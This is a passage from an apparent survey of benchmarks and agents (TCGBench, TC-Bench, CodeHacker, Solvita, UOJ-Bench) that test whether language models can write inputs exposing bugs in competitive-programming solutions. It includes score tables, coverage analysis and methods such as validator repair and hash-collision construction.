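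In the second task, the model also receives one wrong program and has to explain the mistake before writing a generator that exposes it. Each problem has five of these target programs, each of which passes at least 60% of the official tests but fails at least one. The researchers ran the generator once and compared the target with one correct program, counting crashes and timeouts as failures along with wrong outputs.

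Both tasks use correct programs in place of a validator, which is a poor substitute because a correct program may run without error on an illegal input. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* that a single correct program isn't enough to filter out invalid inputs, and TCGBench uses only one in the targeted task.

Each model made $n=10$ attempts. If $c$ of them succeeded, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen attempts is a success is

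$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail. With three successes in ten attempts, the score is 30% for $k = 1$ and about 71% for $k = 3$.

Six undergraduates with at least three years of programming contest experience provided the human scores. They had 15 minutes to write each generator. The table's results are percentages, with the NOIP problems before the slash and the standard exercises after it.

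| | Valid generator, one attempt | Hack success rate, one attempt | Hack success rate, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.1 / 95.1 | 90.1 / 82.1 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.1 / 86.7 | 66.7 / 44.1 | 80.0 / 71.0 |
| o3-mini | 86.5 / 85.5 | 62.7 / 49.2 | 83.9 / 68.2 |
| o1 | 88.5 / 89.2 | 58.9 / 48.0 | 85.3 / 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.5 / 78.9 | 52.6 / 42.1 | 91.6 / 76.6 |
| Claude 4 | 88.0 / 91.1 | 37.8 / 32.1 | 65.4 / 55.7 |
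| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.6 / 71.4 | 29.3 / 38.2 | 80.0 / 75.6 |

The best models came close to the volunteers at writing valid generators, but they were at least 23 points behind at breaking a particular program. The extreme case is Claude 4, which wrote valid generators about nine times in ten but broke only about a third of its targets.

Cao and colleagues didn't run the untargeted generators on the wrong programs, so TCGBench has no direct counterpart to Cov@1. The official tests provide a rough substitute. Each target passes at least 60% of them, so a randomly chosen official test breaks it at most 40% of the time. R1 and o3-mini did clearly better than that on the NOIP problems, which suggests that reading the code helped them. The results for Claude 4 and GPT-3.5 don't suggest this. The comparison is rough because a model's untargeted input could be more likely to break a program than the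 average official test.

The models rank differently when each gets ten attempts. GPT-4o broke 91.6% of the NOIP targets, overtaking all the reasoning models, and GPT-3.5 matched R1 at 80.0%. R1 seems to make much the same diagnosis each time, so further attempts add little. GPT-3.5's attempts vary more, so ten of them work a bit like a small test suite, in which only one input has to break the program. GPT-4o's 91.6% isn't comparable with the volunteers' 90.1%, because the volunteers submitted one generator per program, while the ten-attempt score assumes that someone checks all ten and keeps any that work.

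### Telling the models what is wrong

For 66 of the NOIP programs, Cao and colleagues wrote an explanation of the mistake, instructions for exposing it and an example generator. In one example of how these instructions can help, the problem is to write a number in a base that may be negative, using the letters A, B, C and so on for digits above 9. The target program converts such a digit to the letter's character code but prints the code as a number, so for 10 in base −16 it prints 65 instead of A.

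Without help, a model diagnosed the bug as mishandled negative remainders and tried the number −1 in base −2. The program converts this number correctly, and base −2 has no digits above 1. When the prompt included the explanation and the instructions, the model chose a base between −20 and −11 and wrote code to check that the converted number contained a letter.

With such instructions, o3-mini broke 83.2% of the 66 programs at the first attempt, GPT-4o 74.8% and GPT-3.5 58.3%. Without instructions, they had scored 62.7%, 52.6% and 29.3% on all the NOIP targets. The choice of the 66 programs could explain part of the difference, but gains of 20 to 30 points for such different models suggest that finding the mistake is a large part of the difficulty. Even when the prompt explained both the mistake and how to exploit it, though, o3-mini's first generator failed on about one program in six.

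Fine-tuning on the 66 examples also improved Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. Its hack success rate on the standard exercises rose from 28.3% to 40.2% with one attempt and from 56.7% to 91.7% with ten. The 91.7% rate is the highest in the benchmark for those exercises.

This is a remarkable gain from 66 examples, but much of it may have little to do with understanding code. Before fine-tuning, the model often repeated itself and produced no usable generator. In one case it described a program for solving linear equations as an attempt to find the longest common subsequence of two sequences. Fine-tuning taught it the right format and taught it to suspect common mistakes. It frequently reported integer overflow or out-of-bounds array indexes in programs that guarded against them. If it guesses a different common mistake each time, one of ten attempts will often succeed even if it hasn't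 diagnosed the program's actual bug. That would explain why its score was ordinary for one attempt and exceptional for ten.

### Why coverage scores run high

In TestCase-Eval, Qwen3-32B's coverage rose from 50.8% with one input to 82.3% with five. If every input had an independent 50.8% chance of breaking every program, five inputs would have reached

$$1-(1-0.508)^5\approx 97.1\%.$$

They fell short because they kept breaking the same programs. Some wrong programs fail on almost any input and others on almost none, and an average over all of them mostly reflects the ones that are easy to break.

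In this hypothetical example, 100 people each submitted one of five wrong programs for the largest-sum problem, in the numbers shown. A 1 means that the program fails the test.

| Program | People who submitted it | "3 −7 4 2" | "5 −9 1 8 −2 6" | "−5" | 999, repeated 20,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds up the whole line | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: prints the largest single number | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
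| C: adds up the positive numbers | 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: starts `best` at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E: stores sums in single precision | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first test alone breaks 98 of the 100 submissions. A model that produces only a short line with mixed signs scores 98%, and one that also finds both rare errors scores 100%, so the benchmark would hardly distinguish them.

Luo and colleagues built TC-Bench to avoid this. They treat each row of such a table as a vector and find the rank of the matrix, which is the largest number of rows where none is a weighted sum of the others. Here row B is the sum of rows A and E, and row C is the sum of rows A and D. The rank is 3, and A, D and E form a basis, meaning that every other row is a weighted sum of them. On these three programs the first test scores 33%, and a suite must include both "−5" and the long line of 999s to reach 100%.

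The rank also limits how many tests are needed. The second column is identical to the first, so the second test adds nothing. In general, as many tests as the rank are enough to catch every wrong program that the full set catches, provided their columns are linearly independent and span all the others. A program that passes these tests has zeros in their columns. The other columns are linear combinations of these, so the program's entries there are also zero, and it passes the remaining tests.

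A matrix usually has more than one basis, and some are no better than the original set of submissions. A, B and C are also independent, yet all three fail the first test. Luo and colleagues therefore look for the basis whose programs overlap least. They measure the overlap between two programs by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tests that both fail divided by the number that at least one fails. It is 2/3 for A and B, and 0 for A and D. The average over all pairs is 0.61 for the basis A, B, C and 0 for A, D, E. Finding the best basis is too slow for large matrices, so their algorithm starts with a random one and swaps programs as long as the average falls. It repeats this from many random starting points and keeps the best result.

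### What the best test suites caught

Luo and colleagues started with about 2.2 million submissions from sources such as the USA Computing Olympiad and ended with 9,347 wrong C++ programs for 877 problems. Before choosing the bases, they discarded programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, problems in which a single test broke every wrong program, and problems with a rank below 5. For a standard exercise on finding the largest and smallest number in a sliding window, the final step cut 96 wrong programs to 8. One of these allocates space for 510,000 numbers when the input may contain a million, and another reads the answer before adding the latest number to the window.

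In tests of 13 models with five methods of writing test suites, no combination caught more than 63% of the wrong programs. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 62.96%, using the HARDTESTGEN pipeline from *HardTests*. The reasoning version of the same model reached 62.35% with a simpler method, in which the model writes several generators for random inputs and several for edge cases. The paper calls this score HackRate, but it measures coverage, because the models never saw the programs that their tests had to break.

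Both of these methods take the expected outputs from a correct program. When the model also had to produce the outputs, either directly or by writing its own solution, no combination exceeded 36.03%, partly because a test with a wrong output is useless. Some inputs were also too hard to construct. One problem accepts only a particular kind of connected graph, and none of the methods produced a valid input for it. Increasing the number of tests from the rank to twice the rank gave the largest gain, and results had largely levelled off by five times the rank.

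Much of the difference from TestCase-Eval's scores comes from how the wrong programs were selected. Luo and colleagues ran the same test suites, written by Claude Sonnet 4 for 100 problems, on different sets of wrong programs. The suites that used separate generators for random inputs and edge cases caught nearly 100% of an unfiltered set and just over 50% of TC-Bench. Drawing 20 wrong programs per problem at random, roughly as in TestCase-Eval, gave scores almost as high as those on the unfiltered set. Choosing five programs that pass at least 60% of the tests, as Cao and colleagues did for TCGBench, gave much lower scores. Luo and colleagues object that five programs can't represent a problem whose matrix has a rank of 20 or 30.

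This also affects the comparison between targeted and untargeted inputs. TestCase-Eval draws its targets from a set full of easily broken programs, so a model can score around 50% without looking at the code. A better test of whether a model can read code would use only targets that its own untargeted inputs had missed. REFUTE, with its random-search filter, comes closer to this, and models scored far lower on it. TC-Bench has no targeted task, so it can't be used to test this.

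TC-Bench gives a rare failure as much weight as a common one, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the suites would let through 40% of the wrong programs people submit. The unfiltered figure is the right one for estimating how many real submissions a suite will reject. TC-Bench's weighting is more useful when a single missed error matters. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* shows how much two such measures can differ. Its test suites detected 90.62% of wrong programs, but their "verifier accuracy", which requires a suite to catch every wrong program for a problem, was only 32.58%.

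Later methods for writing test suites have higher reported scores. *CodeContests-O* reports that its tests reject 90.30% of wrong programs in a collection of 11 million solutions, after a model revised the tests using the results of running them on known correct and incorrect programs. *AutoCode* reports close to 99% agreement with official verdicts, compared with less than 81% for HardTests. These figures do not establish progress over TC-Bench's 60%, because they come from different collections of programs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against ranking methods by scores from unrelated set-ups.

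The matrix can't distinguish two different mistakes that fail the same tests, because its columns are the official tests. Program C adds up the positive numbers, a different mistake from A's or D's, but the basis leaves it out because its row happens to be the sum of theirs. A wrong program that passes every official test has a row of zeros and can't be part of any basis. Shi and colleagues looked for such programs and added the inputs that broke them to existing test suites.

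## CodeHacker: an agent that breaks programs weak tests had accepted

Contest sites rarely publish their official tests, so researchers who want to score or train models on contest problems make their own, and these substitutes accept some wrong programs. In February 2026 Shi and colleagues released CodeHacker, an agent that reads such a program and looks for an input that breaks it. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the underlying model, it broke 64.83% of its targets. Adding successful hacks to the tests raised the share of wrong programs they reject from about 85% to 96%. Most of that gain comes from the programs the agent targeted, so it is weak evidence of how well the tests would catch new ones.

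### Programs that only the official tests reject

The targets come from CodeContests+, a dataset of 11,690 problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *CodeContests+*) built it from an older dataset, CodeContests, whose makers had produced many tests by altering existing ones. Such changes often break a problem's rules, and only 67.1% of 1.18 million of these tests followed them. For each problem, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a new input generator and about 20 commands for running it, covering small, large and special inputs. Another model wrote a validator, and the first had to revise its generator until every input passed.

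Test-suite generation of this kind misses some of the mistakes people make. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compared several ways of writing tests on 41 problems. With up to 50 inputs per problem, the CodeContests+ method caught 80.9% of a pool of wrong programs and a coding agent caught 95.2%. These figures compare the methods on that pool and aren't absolute detection rates.

CodeContests also has millions of submissions labelled with the original judge's verdict, which makes it easy to find programs that slipped through. A submission is a target for CodeHacker if it passes every CodeContests+ test but the original judge rejected it. Shi and colleagues found about 6,000 such pairs of problem and program, and built their benchmark CodeHackerBench from them. The official tests therefore already expose the error in every target, although the agent can't see those tests. (UOJ-Bench,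 a later benchmark, uses human hacks to find programs that even the standard tests accept.)

### Attacking the judge first

A hack is only as reliable as the software that judges it, and language models wrote the validators and checkers in CodeContests+. CodeHacker therefore begins by trying to fool them. For the validator, the model proposes one legal input that the validator might reject and one illegal input that it might accept:

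```
failed_attempts = 0
while failed_attempts < K:
    legal, illegal = propose_inputs(validator)
    if validator rejects legal or accepts illegal:
        validator = rewrite(validator, legal, illegal)
        failed_attempts = 0
    else:
        failed_attempts += 1
```

The agent keeps the validator once `K` attempts in a row have failed to fool it.

This uncovered both overly strict and overly loose validators. In one problem, memory blocks have size $2^b$ with $b$ from 0 to 29, but the validator required $b$ to be at least 1, so no test could include a block of size 1. Another problem allows at most 100,000 friendships among 2,000 people. Its validator accepted tests with a friendship between every possible pair, nearly two million in total, so a correct program designed for the stated limit could run out of time.

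The loop's weak point is that the model itself decides which inputs are legal. If it misreads the problem statement, it can replace a correct validator with a faulty one. People reviewed all the modified validators and checkers, which should have caught most such mistakes. They also wrote or patched them by hand in fewer than 5% of cases, mainly for problems rated above 2000.

The loop for checkers is similar, except that the model proposes a wrong output that looks right and a correct output that differs from the reference solution's. In one problem, contestants split a phone number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens, so the only answer for 1234 is "12-34". The checker in CodeContests+ overlooked a hyphen at the end and would also have accepted "12-34-". The agent might misjudge an output and wrongly change the checker, so it uses only tiny inputs, works out the answer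 step by step, and has a separate model verify it.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of these repairs on 1,000 problems that need a special checker, using two rates. The true negative rate is the share of submissions labelled wrong that the tests reject, and the true positive rate is the share of submissions labelled correct that they accept. Repairing the validators lowered the true negative rate from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had failed only on illegal inputs. Repairing the checkers raised it to 84.04%, and raised the true positive rate from 95.50% to 96.62%.

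### From a suspected flaw to an input

The model first analyzes the target program's code. It can also run the program on small inputs and use Python for calculations. If it suspects that a program fails on disconnected graphs, it can try a graph of two isolated points. If a program computes the binomial coefficient $\binom{2N}{N}$, it can use a short script to find that the result overflows a 64-bit integer from $N=34$ onwards.

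Next, the model writes an input generator in C++ aimed at the suspected flaw. If the generated input is illegal or the target program handles it correctly, the model receives that result as feedback and tries again, for up to five attempts in total.

One successful hack broke a program meant to write $N$ as the sum of four different positive integers, at least three of which must be products of two different primes. The program always used 6, 10 and 14, with $N-30$ as the fourth number. The agent noticed that the fourth number can repeat one of the others, which happens when $N$ is 36, 40 or 44. Trying every small $N$ would have found this too, but the dataset's tests had missed it.

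If the aimed inputs fail, CodeHacker falls back on a stress test. The model writes a generator for random inputs, mostly close to the largest size allowed, with occasional small edge cases. This test is also meant to find crashes, overflows and slow programs, unlike the stress tests in REFUTE, which searched through small inputs.

In the paper's example of a successful stress test, contestants have to choose as many of the numbers from 1 to $n$ as possible so that the product of their factorials is a perfect square. The target program decides which numbers to leave out by testing whether certain products are squares, and it fails for $n=998{,}787$. Shi and colleagues blame a rule of thumb with no basis in number theory, but the rule is right for this $n$. The program multiplies 499,392 by 998,787 and gets 498,786,237,504, which is exactly $706{,}248^2$ and correctly implies that leaving out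 two numbers is enough.

The counterexample is valid even though the diagnosis is wrong. The program fails because it stores these numbers in a type that has only 32 bits on Codeforces, which runs on Windows. The product wraps around to 570,031,168, which isn't a square, so the program leaves out three numbers. On most Linux systems the same type has 64 bits, and the program would have answered correctly. Shi and colleagues caught the error only because they had copied the compilers and settings that Codeforces uses.

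### Making two strings look the same

The third source of inputs is for programs that use hashing. Comparing long strings letter by letter is slow, so some programs turn each string into a single number, its hash, and compare those. A common choice is the polynomial hash

$$h(a)=\left(\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}a_j\,q^{\,j}\right)\bmod p,$$

where $a_j$ is the number that stands for letter $j$, $L$ is the length, and the base $q$ and modulus $p$ are fixed numbers in the program. Equal strings always have equal hashes. Two different strings can also have the same hash, which is called a collision, and the program will then treat them as equal.

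If there are a billion possible hash values, two random strings collide with a probability of only one in a billion. But 37,000 strings form almost 700 million pairs. This is the birthday paradox, by which a group of just 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. With $n$ random strings and $M$ hash values, the chance of at least one collision is about

$$1-e^{-n^2/(2M)}.$$

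The probability of a collision reaches one half at $n\approx1.18\sqrt{M}$ strings, which is about 37,000 for $M=10^9$. With 100,000 strings it exceeds 99%. CodeHacker looks only for collisions between two separate pools, so it needs somewhat more strings in total, about 26,000 in each pool for an even chance.

This method is impractical when there are far more hash values. Many programs let 64-bit arithmetic overflow, so their modulus is effectively $2^{64}$, and an even chance of a collision would take about five billion strings. For a program that compares two hashes with different moduli near a billion, it would take more than a billion strings. CodeHacker uses lattice reduction to construct collisions for polynomial hashes like these.

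Write $d_j=a_j-b_j$ for the difference between two strings at position $j$. The strings collide if

$$\sum_j d_j\,q^{\,j}\equiv0\pmod p.$$

For lowercase letters, each difference must lie between −25 and 25, and at least one must not be zero. In a toy example with $p=101$, $q=10$, and letters numbered a = 0, b = 1 and so on, the differences $(1,0,1)$ work because $1+100=101$. The strings "bab" and "aaa" have these differences, and both hash to 0.

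In a realistic case, the differences that satisfy the equation form a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with one dimension per letter. Most points in it have coordinates far too large to be differences between letters, so the task is to find a short vector. CodeHacker sets up a slightly larger lattice whose vectors have the form

$$\left(\lambda\Big(\sum_j d_j\,q^{\,j}+kp\Big),\;d_0,\;d_1,\dots,d_{L-1}\right),$$

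where $k$ is any integer and $\lambda$ is a very large number. If the first entry isn't zero, $\lambda$ makes the vector long, so a short vector should satisfy the collision equation and also have small differences. A standard algorithm, a variant of one called LLL, then repeatedly combines long vectors into shorter ones. With several hashes, each gets its own entry of this kind.

Either way, the attacker has to know the base and the modulus. A program that picks its base at random on each run is safe from a collision prepared in advance. CodeHacker used the hash attack on only about 0.4% of submissions, but the attack broke all of them.

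### Hack success rates

Shi and colleagues ran the agent with several models. They also measured how many contest problems some of these models could solve, judged first by the original tests and then by those tests with the hacks added. The attempt counts in the table are averages over successful hacks that the model aimed at a suspected flaw. The other figures are percentages.

| Model | Hack success rate | Attempts | Solved, original tests | Solved, hacks added |
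|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83 | 1.24 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.40 | 1.35 | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.37 | 1.58 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.65 | 1.62 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.64 | 1.89 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 23.76 | 2.45 | 61.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, no reasoning | 20.06 | 2.68 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 10.00 | 2.91 | 51.0 | 47.5 |

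DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.83% of the targets when it reasoned before answering and 23.76% when it did not. REFUTE had already suggested that reasoning helps, since R1 did about twice as well as V3, but those two models were trained differently, while this comparison uses the same model in two modes.

The table is also evidence that breaking programs and solving problems are partly separate abilities. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved almost the same share of problems, but GPT-5-Mini's share of targets broken was 16 percentage points higher.

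CodeHacker's success rates are far higher than REFUTE's 9%, but the tasks are different. CodeHacker has up to five attempts, it learns after each whether the target failed, and making a program too slow counts as success. The extra attempts probably helped the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, less than one might expect. Its successful hacks took 1.24 attempts on average, so at least three quarters of them worked the first time.

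Shi and colleagues then removed parts of the agent one at a time, with GPT-5-Mini as the model. Its success rate fell from 51.40% to 46.60% when it couldn't revise a failed input. Without the code analysis it was 49.86%, without stress tests 50.12%, and without hash attacks 51.00%. The loss of a point and a half without code analysis hardly supports their claim that the analysis is vital. If each version of the agent attacked all 6,000 targets, chance could produce a difference of about a point between two runs.

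Most of the agent's success therefore seems to come from a reasoning model that reads the program and writes a generator. The parts may overlap, though. For instance, an agent that skips the analysis can still learn from a failed attempt, so testing the agent without one part would understate what that part adds to a bare model. Still, the results fit those from REFUTE, where letting models run code noticeably helped only R1.

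### Did the stronger tests catch new errors?

With the hacks added, the tests rejected many more of the submissions labelled wrong. Shi and colleagues call the strengthened dataset CodeContests++. They compared it with earlier datasets on 2,000 problems, half of which need a special checker, after removing illegal inputs from every dataset. In TACO, one of the earlier datasets, a language model wrote out the test inputs directly. The table gives true negative rates in percent.

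| Tests | Ordinary problems | Problems with a special checker |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 76.33 | 77.69 |
| HardTests | 79.25 | 75.37 |
| TACO | 83.70 | 85.48 |
| CodeContests+ | 85.72 | 84.04 |
| CodeContests+ with hacks | 96.31 | 96.05 |

The trouble is that the submissions behind these rates include the agent's targets. CodeContests+ accepts 14.28% of the wrong submissions to the ordinary problems, and wrong submissions that it accepts are exactly what CodeHacker attacks. Every successful hack automatically turns its own target from an accepted program into a rejected one. Suppose the agent breaks 64.83% of them, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate, and no hack breaks any program except its own target. The true negative rate would still rise to

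$$85.72+0.6483\times14.28\approx94.98\%.$$

The actual rate is 96.31%, so nearly nine tenths of the gain could come from hacks that broke the programs they were written for. The rest may come from hacks that also broke other submissions, which Shi and colleagues say happened often, or from combining the hacks of several models.

The rate does show that the agent corrected many wrong verdicts in this dataset. But the comparison with HardTests and the other datasets is unfair, because only CodeHacker's tests could be fitted to these submissions. A better experiment, which the paper does not describe, would split each problem's submissions in two, write hacks against one half, and measure the true negative rate on the other.

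The models' solve rates are a better test, because the programs these models wrote were not among the targets. DeepSeek V3.2's programs failed 16.7% of the time on the original tests and 18.4% once the hacks were added, so the hacks accounted for about 9% of the failures. That share was between 5% and 9% for the other models, and 11% for human submissions to ordinary problems. The hacks therefore seem to catch errors in new programs too, though at a somewhat lower rate.

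These figures are also evidence that models and people make some of the same mistakes, since inputs written to break human programs also broke programs written by models. They don't measure how many of the models' wrong programs still pass. Shi and colleagues point out that GPT-5-Mini overtakes Gemini 3.0 Flash once the hacks are added, but Gemini led by 0.2 points before and GPT-5-Mini leads by 0.2 points after, differences too small to rank them.

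Adding the hacks also slightly lowered the true positive rate, from 96.02% to 95.86% on ordinary problems and from 96.62% to 96.38% on those with special checkers. Shi and colleagues take this as a good sign, because some programs that the official judge accepted must have hidden errors. They may be right, but faulty tests would also lower the rate. Experts checked a random sample of 600 hacks and found all of them valid, which makes an error rate above about 0.5% unlikely. Even so, the whole decline on the 1,000 problems with special checkers could come from two or three problems where bad inputs made every correct program fail.

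### Training on the strengthened tests

Shi and colleagues also used the tests to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. For each problem the model wrote eight programs and got the usual reward of 1 or 0 for each. The training algorithm, DAPO, compares each program's reward $R_i$ with those of the other seven:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

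Programs with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose two of the eight programs are wrong but weak tests accept all eight. The rewards are then equal, so the model learns nothing from this problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) notes the same limitation in GRPO, a closely related algorithm. If a single hack breaks the two wrong programs, the mean reward falls to 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct program now gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so the model can learn from the problem.

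The training problems came from Codeforces, and Shi and colleagues tested the model on 287 problems from AtCoder, another contest site. The table below gives the number of problems solved, calculated from the success rates in the paper's appendix. All columns except the last are for one attempt per problem.

| Training | Easy (67) | Medium (68) | Hard (152) | All (287) | All, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
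| None | 61 | 43 | 18 | 122 | 153 |
| CodeContests+ | 63 | 40 | 23 | 126 | 157 |
| CodeContests+ with hacks | 63 | 45 | 26 | 134 | 163 |

This evidence avoids the problem with the true negative rate, since both the problems and the programs are new, but it is weak. Adding the hacks raised the number of solved problems by eight with one attempt and by six with five, while the standard error of each one-attempt total is about eight. The model trained on CodeContests+ solved three fewer medium problems than the untrained one, which gives an idea of the noise. Shi and colleagues report one training result per dataset, so it is hard to separate the effect of the hacks from chance variation between runs.

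Other experiments also suggest that better tests have small effects. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on CodeContests and on CodeContests+, and averaged 15 answers per problem to reduce noise. The better tests in CodeContests+ raised the model's success rate by 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. Zhang trained with five random seeds for each set of tests and found practically no difference, though on much simpler tasks.

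Better tests alone may also not be enough. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also uses faulty programs to strengthen CodeContests+, but argues that progress from improving the tests has stalled. Generated tests still reject some correct programs, which then earn nothing under an all-or-nothing reward. The paper proposes combining the tests with a more gradual reward.

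### Solvita: hacking a program before submitting it

*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) uses the same kind of attack to write better programs. It divides the work of solving a contest problem among four agents. The Planner chooses an approach, the Solver writes the program, the Oracle builds tests for it, and the Hacker looks for errors that the tests have missed. If the Hacker breaks the program, the Solver repairs it. The Hacker closely resembles CodeHacker. It analyses the code with the help of small experiments, then tries targeted inputs, stress tests or hash collisions for up to three rounds.

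CodeHacker can rely on a trusted reference solution, but a system that is still solving the problem has none. The Oracle has to write its own, and if that solution is wrong, the Hacker may reject a correct program. Li and colleagues tested both on programs with known official verdicts. With GPT-5.4, the Hacker alone detected 85.2% of the wrong programs but also rejected 8.2% of the correct ones. The Oracle alone detected 79.8% and rejected 3.9%. Together they detected 90.6% and rejected 4.6%. The Oracle presumably helps filter out false hacks, since the combination rejects fewer correct programs than the Hacker alone.

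Some of these rejections may be right, because the official tests can miss errors too. Li and colleagues looked at the problems where Solvita had rejected an officially accepted program. With GPT-5.4, they confirmed that Solvita's tests were better than the official ones for 17.9% of these problems. To count, a test had to break more than a tenth of the other accepted programs and pass a manual check. This rule excludes errors that only one or two people made, so the true share could be higher.

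Solvita also learns from experience without changing the language model. Each agent has a memory of earlier problems, and rewards determine which entries it retrieves later. The Hacker's reward for a round is

$$0.20\,v+0.55\,b+0.25\,s,$$

minus a penalty for generators that don't compile. Here $v$ is the share of inputs that are legal, $b$ is the share of legal inputs that break the program, and $s$ is the average severity of the failures, from 0.5 for a wrong answer to 1 for a crash of the testing environment. If three of four inputs are legal and one of those three produces a wrong answer, the reward is about 0.46. An attack that earns high rewards on, say, graph problems becomes more likely on similar problems.

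GPT-5.4 solved 40.0% of 165 CodeContests problems by itself and 67.7% with the four agents before any memory training. Training the Hacker's memory on 4,500 problems raised the figure to 72.0%, compared with 75.6% for the same amount of training of the Solver's memory and 74.1% for the Oracle's. The full system reached 82.4%. On each of the two other problem sets, training the Hacker's memory added 3.5 points.

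The 4.3-point gain on CodeContests measures the value of the memory, not of hacking, because the version that scored 67.7% already had a Hacker. Li and colleagues don't report a version with the other three agents and no Hacker, so the Hacker's share of the jump from 40.0% to 67.7% is unknown. The scores may be averages over several runs, since 67.7% of 165 problems is 111.7, which isn't a whole number.

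Most successful attacks came in the first two rounds, and rounds after the third rarely revealed anything new. The Hacker often found errors in how a program implemented an algorithm, but almost never broke wrong programs for problems that depend on number theory or combinatorial identities. All three kinds of attack frequently failed on these programs because the model didn't recognise the mistake.

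## UOJ-Bench: errors that standard tests miss

Most of the programs in the earlier benchmarks have overt errors, which the standard tests expose. A program has a covert error if it is wrong but passes all the standard tests. REFUTE has only 42 such programs. UOJ-Bench, which Xu and colleagues released in June 2026, has 1,046, each of which received full marks before someone hacked it. Gemini 3 Pro broke 44% of these programs with one attempt each. When it could keep trying, it broke 93 of a sample of 100.

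### A million hacks on Codeforces

Codeforces has a long history of hacking, so it seems a natural place to collect such programs. For *Codehacks*, Hort and Moonen (2025) downloaded the site's record of hacking attempts in November 2024. It covered 1,002,339 attempts, of which 393,382 (39%) succeeded. The paper gives the share as 42.1%, which doesn't match its own counts. Most successful hacks made the target print a wrong answer. About 15% of all attempts failed because the input was illegal, so people often make this mistake too.

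The site abbreviates long inputs in this record, and nobody can rerun a hack with the middle of its input missing. Hort and Moonen therefore dropped 104,765 hacks, which left 288,617 for 5,578 problems. The dropped hacks were probably not typical of the full record. An input that makes a program too slow is usually long, so the dataset must have lost many hacks of this kind.

A bigger gap is that the record doesn't include the code of the hacked programs, and the site's rules bar automated visitors from the pages that show it. Hort and Moonen therefore searched Code4Bench, a collection of about 3.4 million Codeforces submissions from 2018, and found 2,196 of the hacked programs, or one for every 131 hacks. A model can still learn from the remaining hacks which inputs tend to break solutions to a given problem, and Hort and Moonen suggest training models to write tests from problem statements.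 But this is test-suite generation, and training for targeted generation would require the missing programs.

Programs hacked during a round had passed only the pretests, and the main tests might have caught many of the same errors. Hort and Moonen's description of the hacks as revealing errors that the standard tests miss is therefore only partly true.

### How the Universal Online Judge handles a hack

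The Universal Online Judge (UOJ) is a Chinese site with problems from national contests, international olympiads and the training of China's olympiad team. Its users can attack programs that already have full marks. The site judges each attack with a validator, a reference solution and a checker, much as Codeforces does.

After a successful hack, the system adds the input to the problem's "extra tests" and reruns every full-score program for that problem. A single hack can therefore expose the same mistake in many programs. *CSES* (Laaksonen and Talvitie, 2020) describes the same rule on a Finnish site. On Codeforces, by contrast, a program hacked after the contest keeps its contest verdict.

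Rerunning the old programs also helps check the hack. Suppose the reference solution for the largest-sum problem starts `best` at 0, and someone submits "-5" against a correct program. The reference solution prints 0 and the correct program prints −5, so the hack appears to succeed. But every other correct program also prints −5, so nearly all the accepted programs fail. According to Xu and colleagues, the site's administrators then investigate. If only a few programs fail and the reference solution handles the input correctly, the system accepts the hack.

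This safeguard doesn't catch every error. If a loose validator accepts an illegal input that breaks only a few correct programs, the result looks just like a real hack. And if the reference solution makes the same mistake as the target, the hack fails, so the system doesn't run the other programs again.

People had made 2,193 successful hacks on the site. In 786 of these, the programmer whose work was hacked later submitted a program that got full marks on the strengthened tests. Some may have been improving their programs anyway, but UOJ notifies programmers when someone hacks their work.

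### Easy and hard targets

UOJ-Bench has three tasks: solving a problem, hacking a wrong program and repairing one. The hacking task has 479 easy targets with overt errors and 1,046 hard targets with covert errors. No standard test breaks any of the hard targets, so a model that only reproduced those tests would score zero on them. The hard targets therefore test code reading better than the targets in TestCase-Eval, many of which fail on almost any input.

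Xu and colleagues excluded problems with unusual formats, such as those that need several program files, and problems that depend heavily on randomised algorithms, including rolling hashes. Breaking these algorithms often means searching for a collision rather than finding a flaw in the logic. CodeHacker includes such attacks. The researchers also removed programs that users had written and then hacked themselves for fun, and programs with leftover debugging code. Finally, they reran every target on the current judge, because the site now has faster machines and some programs that once exceeded the time limit no longer do.

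All attacks go through UOJ's own judge, so the benchmark can include problems with several correct outputs and programs that are merely too slow. REFUTE has neither. The paper's percentages imply that 650 of the hard targets print a wrong answer, 332 exceed the time limit and 64 crash. 125 of these targets come from problems that need a custom checker. Deng and colleagues later ran the same targets on their own copy of the judge and reproduced the original results, which makes the data somewhat more trustworthy.

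As in REFUTE, the model answers with an input generator. The prompt tells it that the target program is wrong.

### One attempt per program

The table shows the percentage of targets each model broke in one attempt and the percentage of the benchmark's 672 problems it solved. The last column is the cost of one attack on a hard target, calculated from the paper's token counts and prices.

| Model | Easy targets | Hard targets | Problems solved | Cost per attack (US cents) |
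|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | – | 58.6 | 44.0 | 19.5 |
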